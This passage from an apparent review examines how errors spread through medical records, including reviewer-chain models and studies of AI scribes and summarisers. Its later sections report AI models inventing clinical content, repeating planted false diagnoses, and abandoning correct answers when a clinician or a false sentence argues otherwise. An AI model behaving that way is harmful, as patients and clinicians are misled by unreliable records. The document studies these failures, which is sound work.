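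The researchers scored accuracy by how close each estimate came to the correct one. Average accuracy rose from 76.3 to 81.3 per cent in the network groups and from 76.8 to 79.3 per cent in the control groups. A second and third look at the case therefore accounted for about half of the network groups' gain, and seeing colleagues' estimates accounted for the rest. Treatment recommendations also improved.

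The least accurate quarter of clinicians benefited most, improving by 14.5 percentage points more than similar clinicians in the control groups. The most accurate half did not get significantly worse. If everyone had simply moved towards the average, the best clinicians would have lost accuracy. Centola and colleagues explain that people with accurate estimates tend to revise them less, so over several rounds the group moves towards those estimates.

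This is evidence that sharing judgements can help when clinicians form them independently first. It does not prove that forming them first was essential, because no group saw the average before reading the case. The clinicians were also paid for accuracy, judged typical cases with accepted answers, and knew that the estimates came from colleagues judging the same patient. On a ward, an inherited diagnosis usually comes from one person, who may have copied it.

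Using the method routinely would also take a lot of clinicians' time. A trial took up to eight minutes, so five clinicians assessing one patient this way would spend up to 40 minutes between them. That might be reasonable for a difficult case, but not for every patient with stomach pain. Since the patients were invented, the experiment measured how accurate decisions were, not whether patients were harmed.

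### What patients find in their own notes

Patients know some of the source evidence better than any clinician, and since 2021 US rules have generally given them prompt online access to their notes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three health systems that had opened their notes earlier. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1 per cent) said they had found a mistake at some time. Of those, 42.3 per cent called the worst mistake serious, including 9.9 per cent who called it very serious. About one reader in eleven had therefore found a mistake they thought was serious.

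The researchers classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5 per cent) and medical history (23.9 per cent). One patient's notes listed lung cancer, but the patient had only had a collapsed lung, in 1976. Others said their notes described examinations that had never taken place, and 23 people found information about a different patient.

One report describes an error that a reviewer who reads only summaries would miss. The summary of a patient's pathology report listed two lymph nodes to which cancer had spread, but the detailed report listed three, which changed the stage of the cancer and the treatment options. The patient had read the detailed report as well as the summary, which was all the doctor had read.

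These figures describe what patients believed, which nobody checked against other evidence. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* cautions that some reports may be disagreements with a doctor rather than errors. In that survey, 12.4 per cent of 210 patients identified a mistake, and in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8 per cent of 445 had noticed one. The true catch rate is unknown because none of these percentages measures how many mistakes the patients overlooked.

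Having patients review their notes costs hospitals little until someone has to investigate a report, but it does not protect everyone equally. Only about a fifth of the people Bell and colleagues invited answered the survey. Respondents with no education beyond high school were less likely to report a serious mistake, which may mean they noticed fewer. Patients with dementia are also less able to check their notes.

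An error still has to be corrected after someone finds it, and the survey did not ask whether that happened. One patient wrote that a surprised clinician immediately fixed a wrong genetic test result. Another patient was in recovery from addiction, but the history kept describing current drug use. Even requests from other professionals often fail, as British hospital staff found when they asked family doctors to remove disproved penicillin allergy labels.

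*Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had to put corrections on the to-do list for medical appointments. "I think everyone has assumed the person before them has done it," the patient said of checking the history. The patient wanted doctors to go through what they had written during the visit, ask whether it was right, and invite a message about any errors.

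## What an extra reviewer adds when all read the same summary

The patient who kept correcting the notes thought that everyone assumed the previous person had checked the history. Such a chain can have many reviewers who do very little checking. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Any measured figures below come with the name of their study.

### Reading the summary or consulting the source

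The calculation for a wrong entry that passes a series of readers also works for an error in a summary. If each of *n* reviewers independently has a chance *c* of catching the error, it survives them all with probability

*(1 − c)ⁿ*

If *c* is 30 per cent, 24 per cent of errors remain after four reviewers and 6 per cent after eight. By this formula, an organisation could make a chain as reliable as it liked by adding people.

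But a reviewer can catch an error in two ways. With probability *r* the reviewer consults the source evidence, for instance by questioning the patient, and then catches the error with probability *d*. Otherwise the reviewer reads only the summary, and catches the error with probability *s*. So

*c = r × d + (1 − r) × s*

For many errors, *s* is close to zero. For example, a false "history of pulmonary embolism" looks the same on the page as a true one. A fever with no antibiotic is easier to spot.

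With four reviewers, *d* at 60 per cent and *s* at 2 per cent, the results are:

| How often each reviewer consults the source (*r*) | Chance that one reviewer catches the error (*c*) | Errors that survive all four |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | 2.6% |
| Half the time | 31% | 23% |
| One case in ten | 7.8% | 72% |
| Never | 2% | 92% |

Four people have signed the summary in every row. It would take about 45 reviewers who each check one case in ten to match four who always check.

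How reviewers divide the checks also matters. Suppose the four have time for only one source check per case between them. If one reviewer does every check, 38 per cent of errors survive. If each reviewer checks a random quarter of cases, 49 per cent survive, because almost a third of the cases go unchecked. If all four check the same quarter, 70 per cent survive, unless they picked the cases that contain the errors.

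### Errors that no reviewer can see

Even the source can be wrong. If a nurse labels a blood sample with another patient's name, everyone who opens the result will find that it matches the summary. Let *h* be the share of errors that none of the reviewers can detect. The share that survives is then

*h + (1 − h) × (1 − c)ⁿ*

Adding reviewers shrinks the second part but does not change *h*, so the share of errors that survive cannot fall below *h*. If *h* is 5 per cent, 7.4 per cent of errors survive four reviewers who always check, and at least 5 per cent survive a hundred. Only a different kind of evidence, such as a fresh blood sample, would reduce *h*. For reviewers who see only the summary, *h* also includes every error that the summary gives no sign of.

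In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found something similar in a panel of nine AI language models. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1 per cent). If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' answers on those 51 pairs may be defensible.

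### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Reviewers can also miss the same error because they trained in the same way or read the same misleading sentence. The formula *(1 − c)ⁿ* then underestimates the share of errors that all of them miss. In the 2026 trial with planted medication errors, nurses working alone caught 66.3 per cent. Two independent checks at that rate would have caught 88.6 per cent, but pairs of nurses caught 77.7 per cent.

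A simulated job market shows a larger gap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models score real CVs, with each model standing in for a firm that interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the models had ranked applicants independently, 0.3 per cent would have got no interview from any of the 20 firms, but in the simulation about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models' agreement was correct.

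Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of reviewers. If *ρ* is the average correlation between reviewers' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, then *n* reviewers carry as much information as

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches a ceiling of *1 ÷ ρ*. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured *ρ* for AI judges that chose the better of two responses.

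| Panel of AI judges | Average error correlation (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent judges | Ceiling if similar judges joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, each with two sets of instructions | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

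The three leading models were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from the same company. Human annotators in Kohli's data were more independent, with a ratio of 4.0 to 5.8.

Agreement within such a panel is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, but nine independent judges as accurate as those models would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer,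 but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote it.

However, a panel can be more independent without being more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones and doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for a vote among only the three leading models from different companies.

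### Counting one finding several times

Copies of a finding can mislead a reader in much the same way as correlated reviewers. The diagnosis in the copied "gastritis" notes started at even odds, but repetition can also make an unlikely diagnosis look almost certain. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, and a doctor records a finding that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 4). The odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent.

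If three later notes copy the finding, a reader who mistakes the copies for new observations multiplies the odds by four for each one, reaches 64 to 1, and is about 98 per cent sure.

Readers can make this mistake even if they give each copy little weight. Clinicians repeated a reinstated penicillin allergy in a median of 17 notes per patient. If a reader starts out 50 per cent sure of the allergy and treats each of 17 copies as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, they end up 96 per cent sure.

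Hossain and colleagues measured a statistical version of this mistake. When ten judges vote on 100 pairs of responses, they produce 1,000 votes, but the votes still cover only 100 pairs. The researchers drew many such samples and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses. For one type of question, they found a significant preference in 79 per cent of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52 per cent when they treated each pair as one observation. For some other types of question, the choice of test made almost no difference.

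### Information cascades

A chain of people can settle on a wrong answer even if no one double counts evidence. This can happen in what economists call an information cascade, where it makes sense for each person to follow earlier decisions whatever their own evidence suggests.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Each person also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this, reasons that the first person's tip cancels out their own tip for B, and picks A because it was the slight favourite. The second person would have picked A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice. The third person is therefore in the same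 position as the second, and all 100 end up at A.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such chains go wrong. In medical terms, suppose doctors choose in turn between two diagnoses that are equally likely at first. Each doctor has private evidence that points to the right diagnosis 70 per cent of the time, and can see earlier doctors' diagnoses but not their evidence. An undecided doctor follows their own evidence, a rule that Banerjee also used.

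1. The first doctor follows their own evidence.
2. So does the second. If the second doctor's evidence conflicts with the first diagnosis, the two cancel out and leave the doctor undecided.
3. If the first two diagnoses agree, the third doctor adopts them even against contrary evidence, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The third diagnosis then adds no information, so the fourth doctor faces the same choice, as does everyone after that.
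4. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the third doctor starts afresh.

The first two doctors are both right in 49 per cent of chains and both wrong in 9 per cent. In the other 42 per cent, the process starts again. The share of chains that end with the wrong diagnosis is therefore 9 ÷ (49 + 9), or about 15.5 per cent.

A doctor working alone would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Following others reduces that error, but a chain of a hundred doctors uses the evidence of only three or four of them on average, and is about as accurate as a majority vote among five doctors who never saw each other's diagnoses. If each doctor could see all the earlier evidence as well as the diagnoses, a long chain would almost always get the answer right.

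The result changes with small habits, such as how people choose when they are undecided. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed in 1992 that they toss a coin, which raises the share of wrong chains to 24.7 per cent. A slightly more accurate first doctor can raise it further. If the first doctor is right 71 per cent of the time and the rest 70 per cent, the second doctor defers to the first whatever the evidence, and so does everyone else, so the whole chain is wrong 29 per cent of the time. In their later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues mention that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, a traditional safeguard. The 1992 paper suggests withholding the first doctor's opinion from the second, as some breast screening centres do with mammograms.

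The 1992 paper also gives tonsillectomy as a possible example of a medical cascade. In 1938, some English regions removed children's tonsils at half the national rate and others at three times that rate, and the only explanation anyone found was local medical opinion. A cascade could produce this pattern, but so could doctors learning the habit from the same teachers.

Copied errors in hospitals often last longer than the model predicts, as they did in the notes on the man paralysed after his motorcycle crash. In the model, everyone knows that a cascade rests on very little evidence, so the hundredth doctor is no surer than the third, and a single new test result that everyone can see may be enough to break the cascade. Double counting could explain the difference, because a reader who mistakes many copies for many observations will not discard them over one contrary result.

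### Stages that add errors

Other calculations appear to show that more reviewers make a chain worse. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) imagine three AI judges that check a discharge summary in sequence, the first for factual accuracy, the second for medication safety and the third for clarity. If each judge is right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least one errs on 39 per cent of summaries.

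The figure is correct, but it answers a different question from *(1 − c)ⁿ*. The judge of clarity does not recheck the medicines, so each judge adds a chance of error that no other judge removes. If all three looked for the same error, it would survive only if they all missed it. With *p* as each judge's chance of error, here 15 per cent, the possibilities are:

| What counts as failure | Formula | If errors are independent | If the judges always err together |
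|---|---|---|---|
| At least one judge errs | *1 − (1 − p)³* | 39% | 15% |
| Most of the judges err | *3p²(1 − p) + p³* | 6.1% | 15% |
| All three judges err | *p³* | 0.3% | 15% |

Correlation makes the last two kinds of failure more common and the first kind less common, because errors that coincide affect fewer summaries. Li and colleagues wrongly write that correlation increases the compound error in their sequence of judges. Under their own formula, their correlation of 0.6 lowers it from 39 to 19 per cent.

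Li and colleagues also misread the 0.6, which they took from Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce 33 per cent agreement, so the figure is not a correlation coefficient. It happens to be close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for leading models. Li and colleagues present their results as illustrations that still need testing on clinical tasks.

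Most real stages both add errors and catch them. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a ten-stage AI system for reviewing medical research. They calculate that 95 per cent accuracy at each stage would leave only 60 per cent of outputs free of error, but they consider this figure far too pessimistic, partly because people correct errors at several points.

To combine the two formulas, suppose each of ten stages catches a share *c* of the errors it receives and then adds five new ones per 100 documents. If no stage catches any errors, 100 documents end up with 50. If each stage consults the source in one case in ten, as in the first table, the total is about 36. If every stage consults it every time, the total is about eight.

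### Where the model is too simple

In the model, an error disappears once somebody catches it. But the surgeon who read about staples that were never used caught the error and left it in the note. If only half the catches lead to a lasting correction, the share of errors that survive four reviewers who always check rises from 2.6 to 24 per cent.

Reviewers also raise false alarms, which add up as errors from separate stages do. If each of four reviewers objects to 2 per cent of correct summaries, about 8 per cent of them will draw an objection.

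The model may be too pessimistic because it assumes that reviewers choose at random when to consult the source. An experienced reviewer may sense which summaries need checking, but this helps only with errors that leave some trace in the summary.

A final assumption of the model is that reviewers work just as hard when others are also checking. Newer nurses in the medication trial caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when checking alone. Suppose a lone reviewer consults the source in 80 per cent of cases, so that 52 per cent of errors survive. If three colleagues join and each of the four consults it in only 10 per cent of cases, trusting the others to do the rest, 72 per cent of errors survive. To match the lone reviewer, each of the four would have to consult the source in about 23 per cent of cases.

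## How AI-written notes and summaries change the record

Hospitals have begun to use AI systems that write parts of the record or read it for a clinician. Each system is a new stage in the chain and can add errors, pass them on or catch them.

### Where AI enters the record

| AI system | What it reads | What it writes | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe | A recording of the consultation | A draft note | The clinician who edits and signs it, then every later reader |
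| Chart summary | Earlier notes and results | A short account of the patient's history or hospital stay | The next clinician |
| Drafted reply | A patient's message, sometimes with recent notes | An answer to the patient | The clinician who sends it, then the patient |
| Diagnostic suggestion | The case so far | Possible diagnoses or next steps | The clinician, sometimes during the consultation |

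Drafted replies have had the least effect so far. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of them from 2023 to 2025. Clinicians in the hospitals that tried them used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Diagnostic suggestions can arrive much earlier in a doctor's thinking. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a model offered diagnoses while physicians were still questioning the patient.

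The output of one system can become the input of another. Suppose a doctor reads in a chart summary that the man with "PE" once had a clot in his lung. The doctor says, "I see you've had a lung clot," and the man, distracted by his chest pain, does not object. The AI scribe puts "history of pulmonary embolism" in a new note, and the next chart summary draws on that note. Without anyone pasting anything, the record now seems to contain a fresh account from the patient.

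### Less copied text in emergency notes

An AI scribe drafts a note from what people said that day, which removes one reason to copy yesterday's note. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues studied a scribe at 14 emergency departments of one US health system between May 2024 and June 2025 (*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 2026). After adjustment, 9.4 per cent of notes written with the scribe contained copied-forward text, compared with 18.3 per cent of other notes.

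Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, and the typical user did so for only about one note in six. They may have preferred it for patients who could tell a clear story, and typed notes when old text was most useful. The comparison also measured only whether a note contained copied text. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that less copying may make notes more accurate, but they did not check the notes for false statements, omissions or invented content. If a conversation led the scribe to record an embolism the patient never had, the error would have counted as original text.

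### Errors in scribes' notes

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at the University of California, Davis, check 356 AI drafts of their own notes in 2024, usually within hours of the visit. The physicians found that 18 per cent of drafts left out something they would have included, and 11.5 per cent contained something invented. In 19 drafts (5.3 per cent), an error could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another, with a less serious error, listed the spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's.

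*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. Some were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, others were US encounters, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each possible error, and a third settled disagreements. This method found at least one error in 31.3 per cent of the notes.

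| Type of error | Consultations affected, out of 142 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 33 | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy |
| Invented name or sex | 34 | The note named a patient after a chemotherapy drug |
| Working diagnosis left out | 22 | The doctor suspected gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
| History written as an examination | 10 | The note of a telephone call included physical findings |
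| Planned test recorded as done | 11 | The patient still had to book a heart tracing, but the note recorded it as performed that day |

Some of these errors could mislead later clinicians more than a copied sentence would. A doctor who doubts the diagnosis of "gastritis" might look for a heart tracing, read wrongly that the patient has had one, and stop worrying. The invented examination is also worse than a vague summary because a reader would take it for source evidence.

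None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 per cent. The share also depends heavily on the standard used with the checking models. When Fox and colleagues varied that standard on a sample of about a fifth of the notes, the share with errors ranged from 28 to 97 per cent.

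Rates from different studies can look contradictory because some count notes and others count sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, who found invented content in 1.47 per cent of 12,999 sentences. If each note had 30 sentences and errors occurred independently, 36 per cent of notes would contain at least one. About 44 per cent of the invented statements in the evaluation could have affected diagnosis or treatment.

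People make such errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which a scribe company reported invented content in 31 per cent of its AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes on the same visits. The company was judging its own product, but the physicians' figure shows why an AI error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison.

A camera may help an AI scribe with medicine labels, but the scribe can still make mistakes. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could also see the patient's medicines got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. It recorded one patient's prawn allergy as no known allergy.

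### Errors in chart summaries

A model that summarises a chart works from the record rather than from the patient. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a test with 1,664 questions about patients' charts. An automatic grader marked 78 answers as wrong, and a cancer specialist judged that 48 of them, about 3 per cent of all answers, contained clinically significant errors. The specialist did not review the answers the grader passed, so the true rate could be higher. For 16 questions, one wording got a correct answer and another with the same meaning got an answer with a clinically significant error.

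In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated family practice records and reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones. One AI summary included a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The doctor had actually raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The dose change was real, but the invented reason could lead the next doctor to think the diabetes was getting worse.

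Both studies measured whether the output matched the chart. If the chart wrongly listed an embolism, a summary that repeated the error would have scored as accurate.

### When the chart already contains a wrong diagnosis

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested what happens when a model reads a record that another model has altered. They used 300 hospital stays from a research database of intensive care records that predates AI scribes. One model reworded a passage in each patient's notes, then made a second version that added an unsupported diagnosis as an open possibility. Other models summarized the hospital stay from each version. The researchers counted the diagnosis as repeated when it appeared in the summary of the second version but not the first.

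| Model that wrote the summary | Repeated a diagnosis that often accompanies the main illness | Repeated one that rarely does | Accuracy of its ordinary summaries (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

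The two most accurate models repeated the planted diagnoses most often. This makes sense given their instructions, which were to write only from the notes and to keep any expression of doubt. They almost always kept it, and stated the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6 per cent of cases. A model that summarises notes faithfully will also repeat their errors, and it cannot check the notes with the patient.

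Even a low rate of repetition per summary may matter, because the wrong entry stays in the chart and later summaries can repeat it. If a new summary were written each day for five days, and each had an independent 24.6 per cent chance of repeating the entry, the chance that at least one did would be 76 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that omits a diagnosis once may well omit it again.

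A clinician on the research team checked 24 pairs of summaries and thought only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported. The others were mostly reasonable, so some of the repetitions counted in the table were of sensible suggestions. Seven of the 14 were repeated, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The models' overall quality scores hardly moved, so a hospital that monitored only average quality would probably miss the problem.

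In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the record without planting any errors. The next model's summaries were slightly worse than when the researchers added the same amount of copied or templated text. When AI text made up half the record, accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. With less AI text, accuracy fell little or not at all, but the summaries still resembled the clinicians' own less closely.

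Copied notes that a model had only rephrased did no such harm, so the wording was not the cause. When the record contained AI summaries, the next model wrote longer summaries with more statements that the clinician's version did not support, though few contradicted it. The experiment covered only one turn of the loop, because each added summary was based on the original notes, not on an earlier AI summary.

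### When a clinician gives the model a wrong diagnosis

Doctors often tell a model what they suspect before they ask for its opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the model's answer, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses without a clinician's input. It then received the case again with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis.

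When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists an average of 5.4 percentage points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 17.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed no meaningful change. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it an average of 20.4 points more often.

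Seeing the clinician's list therefore helps the average model if more than about 21 per cent of such lists contain the right answer, by the same rule that applied to a colleague's diagnosis. But a doctor who already has the right answer gains little when the model repeats it. If the model is meant to be a second reviewer, its performance when the doctor is wrong matters more, and in those cases seeing the list only made it worse.

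The misleading lists also came with poor next steps, some of which experts judged potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of the potentially fatal steps at least once. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1 per cent. Keeping only steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average share repeated across all models from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps an expert had suggested.

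In a simpler remedy, the researchers added a sentence in which the clinician admitted a lack of confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis in 70.5 per cent of runs by itself, 67.3 per cent after the misleading list, and 73.0 per cent when the admission of doubt was added. GPT-5 without extra reasoning also regained its lost accuracy, and both models still benefited from a good list. Passing on uncertainty may therefore help an AI reader as well as a night doctor, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

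Models that resist incorrect arguments may also resist correct ones. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97 per cent of the time, while the GPT-5 versions with reasoning did so only 6 to 7 per cent of the time. But when those GPT-5 versions had got the diagnosis wrong, they accepted a correct argument only 26 to 28 per cent of the time.

A false statement presented as fact can do more damage than a colleague's opinion. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models medical multiple-choice questions with one false sentence added in support of a wrong answer. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1 to 38.0 per cent. The false sentences did the most harm when they seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note. The models then gave up 69.5 per cent of the answers they had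 originally got right.

At its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up 65.0 per cent of its correct answers, although its predecessor had been the hardest model to mislead in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues. GPT-5.4 gave up 36.1 per cent. Resistance to a clinician's opinion may therefore be a poor predictor of resistance to a false line in a discharge note.

The size of the effect in Zhou and colleagues' test is partly due to its design. A model wrote each false sentence to support a particular wrong answer, whereas errors in a chart rarely support one so directly. Clinical reviewers also judged the original answer still correct in only 84.3 per cent of the items they checked, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. When the question included a true sentence for the right answer and false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5 per cent, almost the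 same as with no added sentences. Even then, the models changed 18.7 per cent of their correct answers to wrong ones.

### What clinicians change in AI drafts

A clinician signs every note an AI scribe drafts, and is supposed to catch any errors before signing. In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians typically changed 9 per cent of the words in a note, and left 143 notes (14.9 per cent) exactly as drafted.

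Physicians may have read the notes they didn't edit, and about two-thirds of the drafts in the quality check had no reported problems. But if physicians left drafts with serious errors unedited as often as other drafts, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. They probably edited the drafts with serious errors more often. Taylor and colleagues did not report how many of the errors remained in the signed notes, and without that number we can't judge how well the physicians' review worked.

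In a study by Kashiouris and colleagues, emergency clinicians spent about as long editing a scribe's draft (19.2 minutes) as a conventional note (18.4 minutes), so they were evidently not just clicking to sign. But editing time does not show what they checked, and an omission is hard to notice in a fluent note because the clinician has to remember what the patient said and realise that it is missing.

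### When the AI's advice is wrong

Researchers know more about how clinicians respond to wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

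When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The study did not use a real AI system, and users might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong this often.

Results are mixed on whether explaining AI advice protects clinicians from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

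A larger experiment appears to favour explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice from GPT-4 | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
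|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They also had better advice to follow, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis. In cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, seeing the reasoning gave no significant advantage.

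The ranked list did worst, although doctors use such lists to keep alternatives open. Perhaps radiologists trusted whatever came first because a list looks like the result of careful thought.

Links to sources let clinicians check an AI system's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Forty-six physicians answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

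The citations made physicians more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When physicians had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the system's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it.

These numbers are small, and the physicians decided for themselves what counted as support. Those already convinced by the answer may have read the citation more generously. Still, the result suggests that links in a chart summary have limits. A link from "history of pulmonary embolism" to an old admission note would lead to those same words, and a busy doctor might accept them as confirmation.

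A system can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions with clinicians for whom the system withheld them. Doing so restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

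### AI as a checker of the record

Software can read a whole chart, which busy doctors rarely do. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark by Chung and colleagues in which the best AI checker used the patient's record to judge statements in AI-written hospital summaries. It agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements. At that rate, the checker and a clinician would disagree on three or four statements in a 50-statement summary, because the checker either missed an error or raised a false alarm.

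The number of alerts depends greatly on the checker's instructions. Fox and colleagues gave one model the same 1,295 possible errors twice. It confirmed 9.3 per cent of them (roughly one per note) under a strict instruction and 79.0 per cent (roughly nine per note) under a lenient one. Doctors already override most drug allergy warnings, and would probably not read nine alerts about every note.

The strict process raised few false alarms in the small samples that clinicians reviewed. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the process had confirmed, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the two clinicians also thought that all 13 of the errors they saw that the process had rejected were real. Either the strict process discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags. The researchers acknowledge that they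 cannot tell from their samples which explanation is right.

A checking model may also miss omissions, as the title of a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), suggests. One set of instructions in that paper tells the model to consider each thing in the note that is worded differently from the conversation. A model following them starts from what the note contains, so it may never consider an allergy that the scribe left out.

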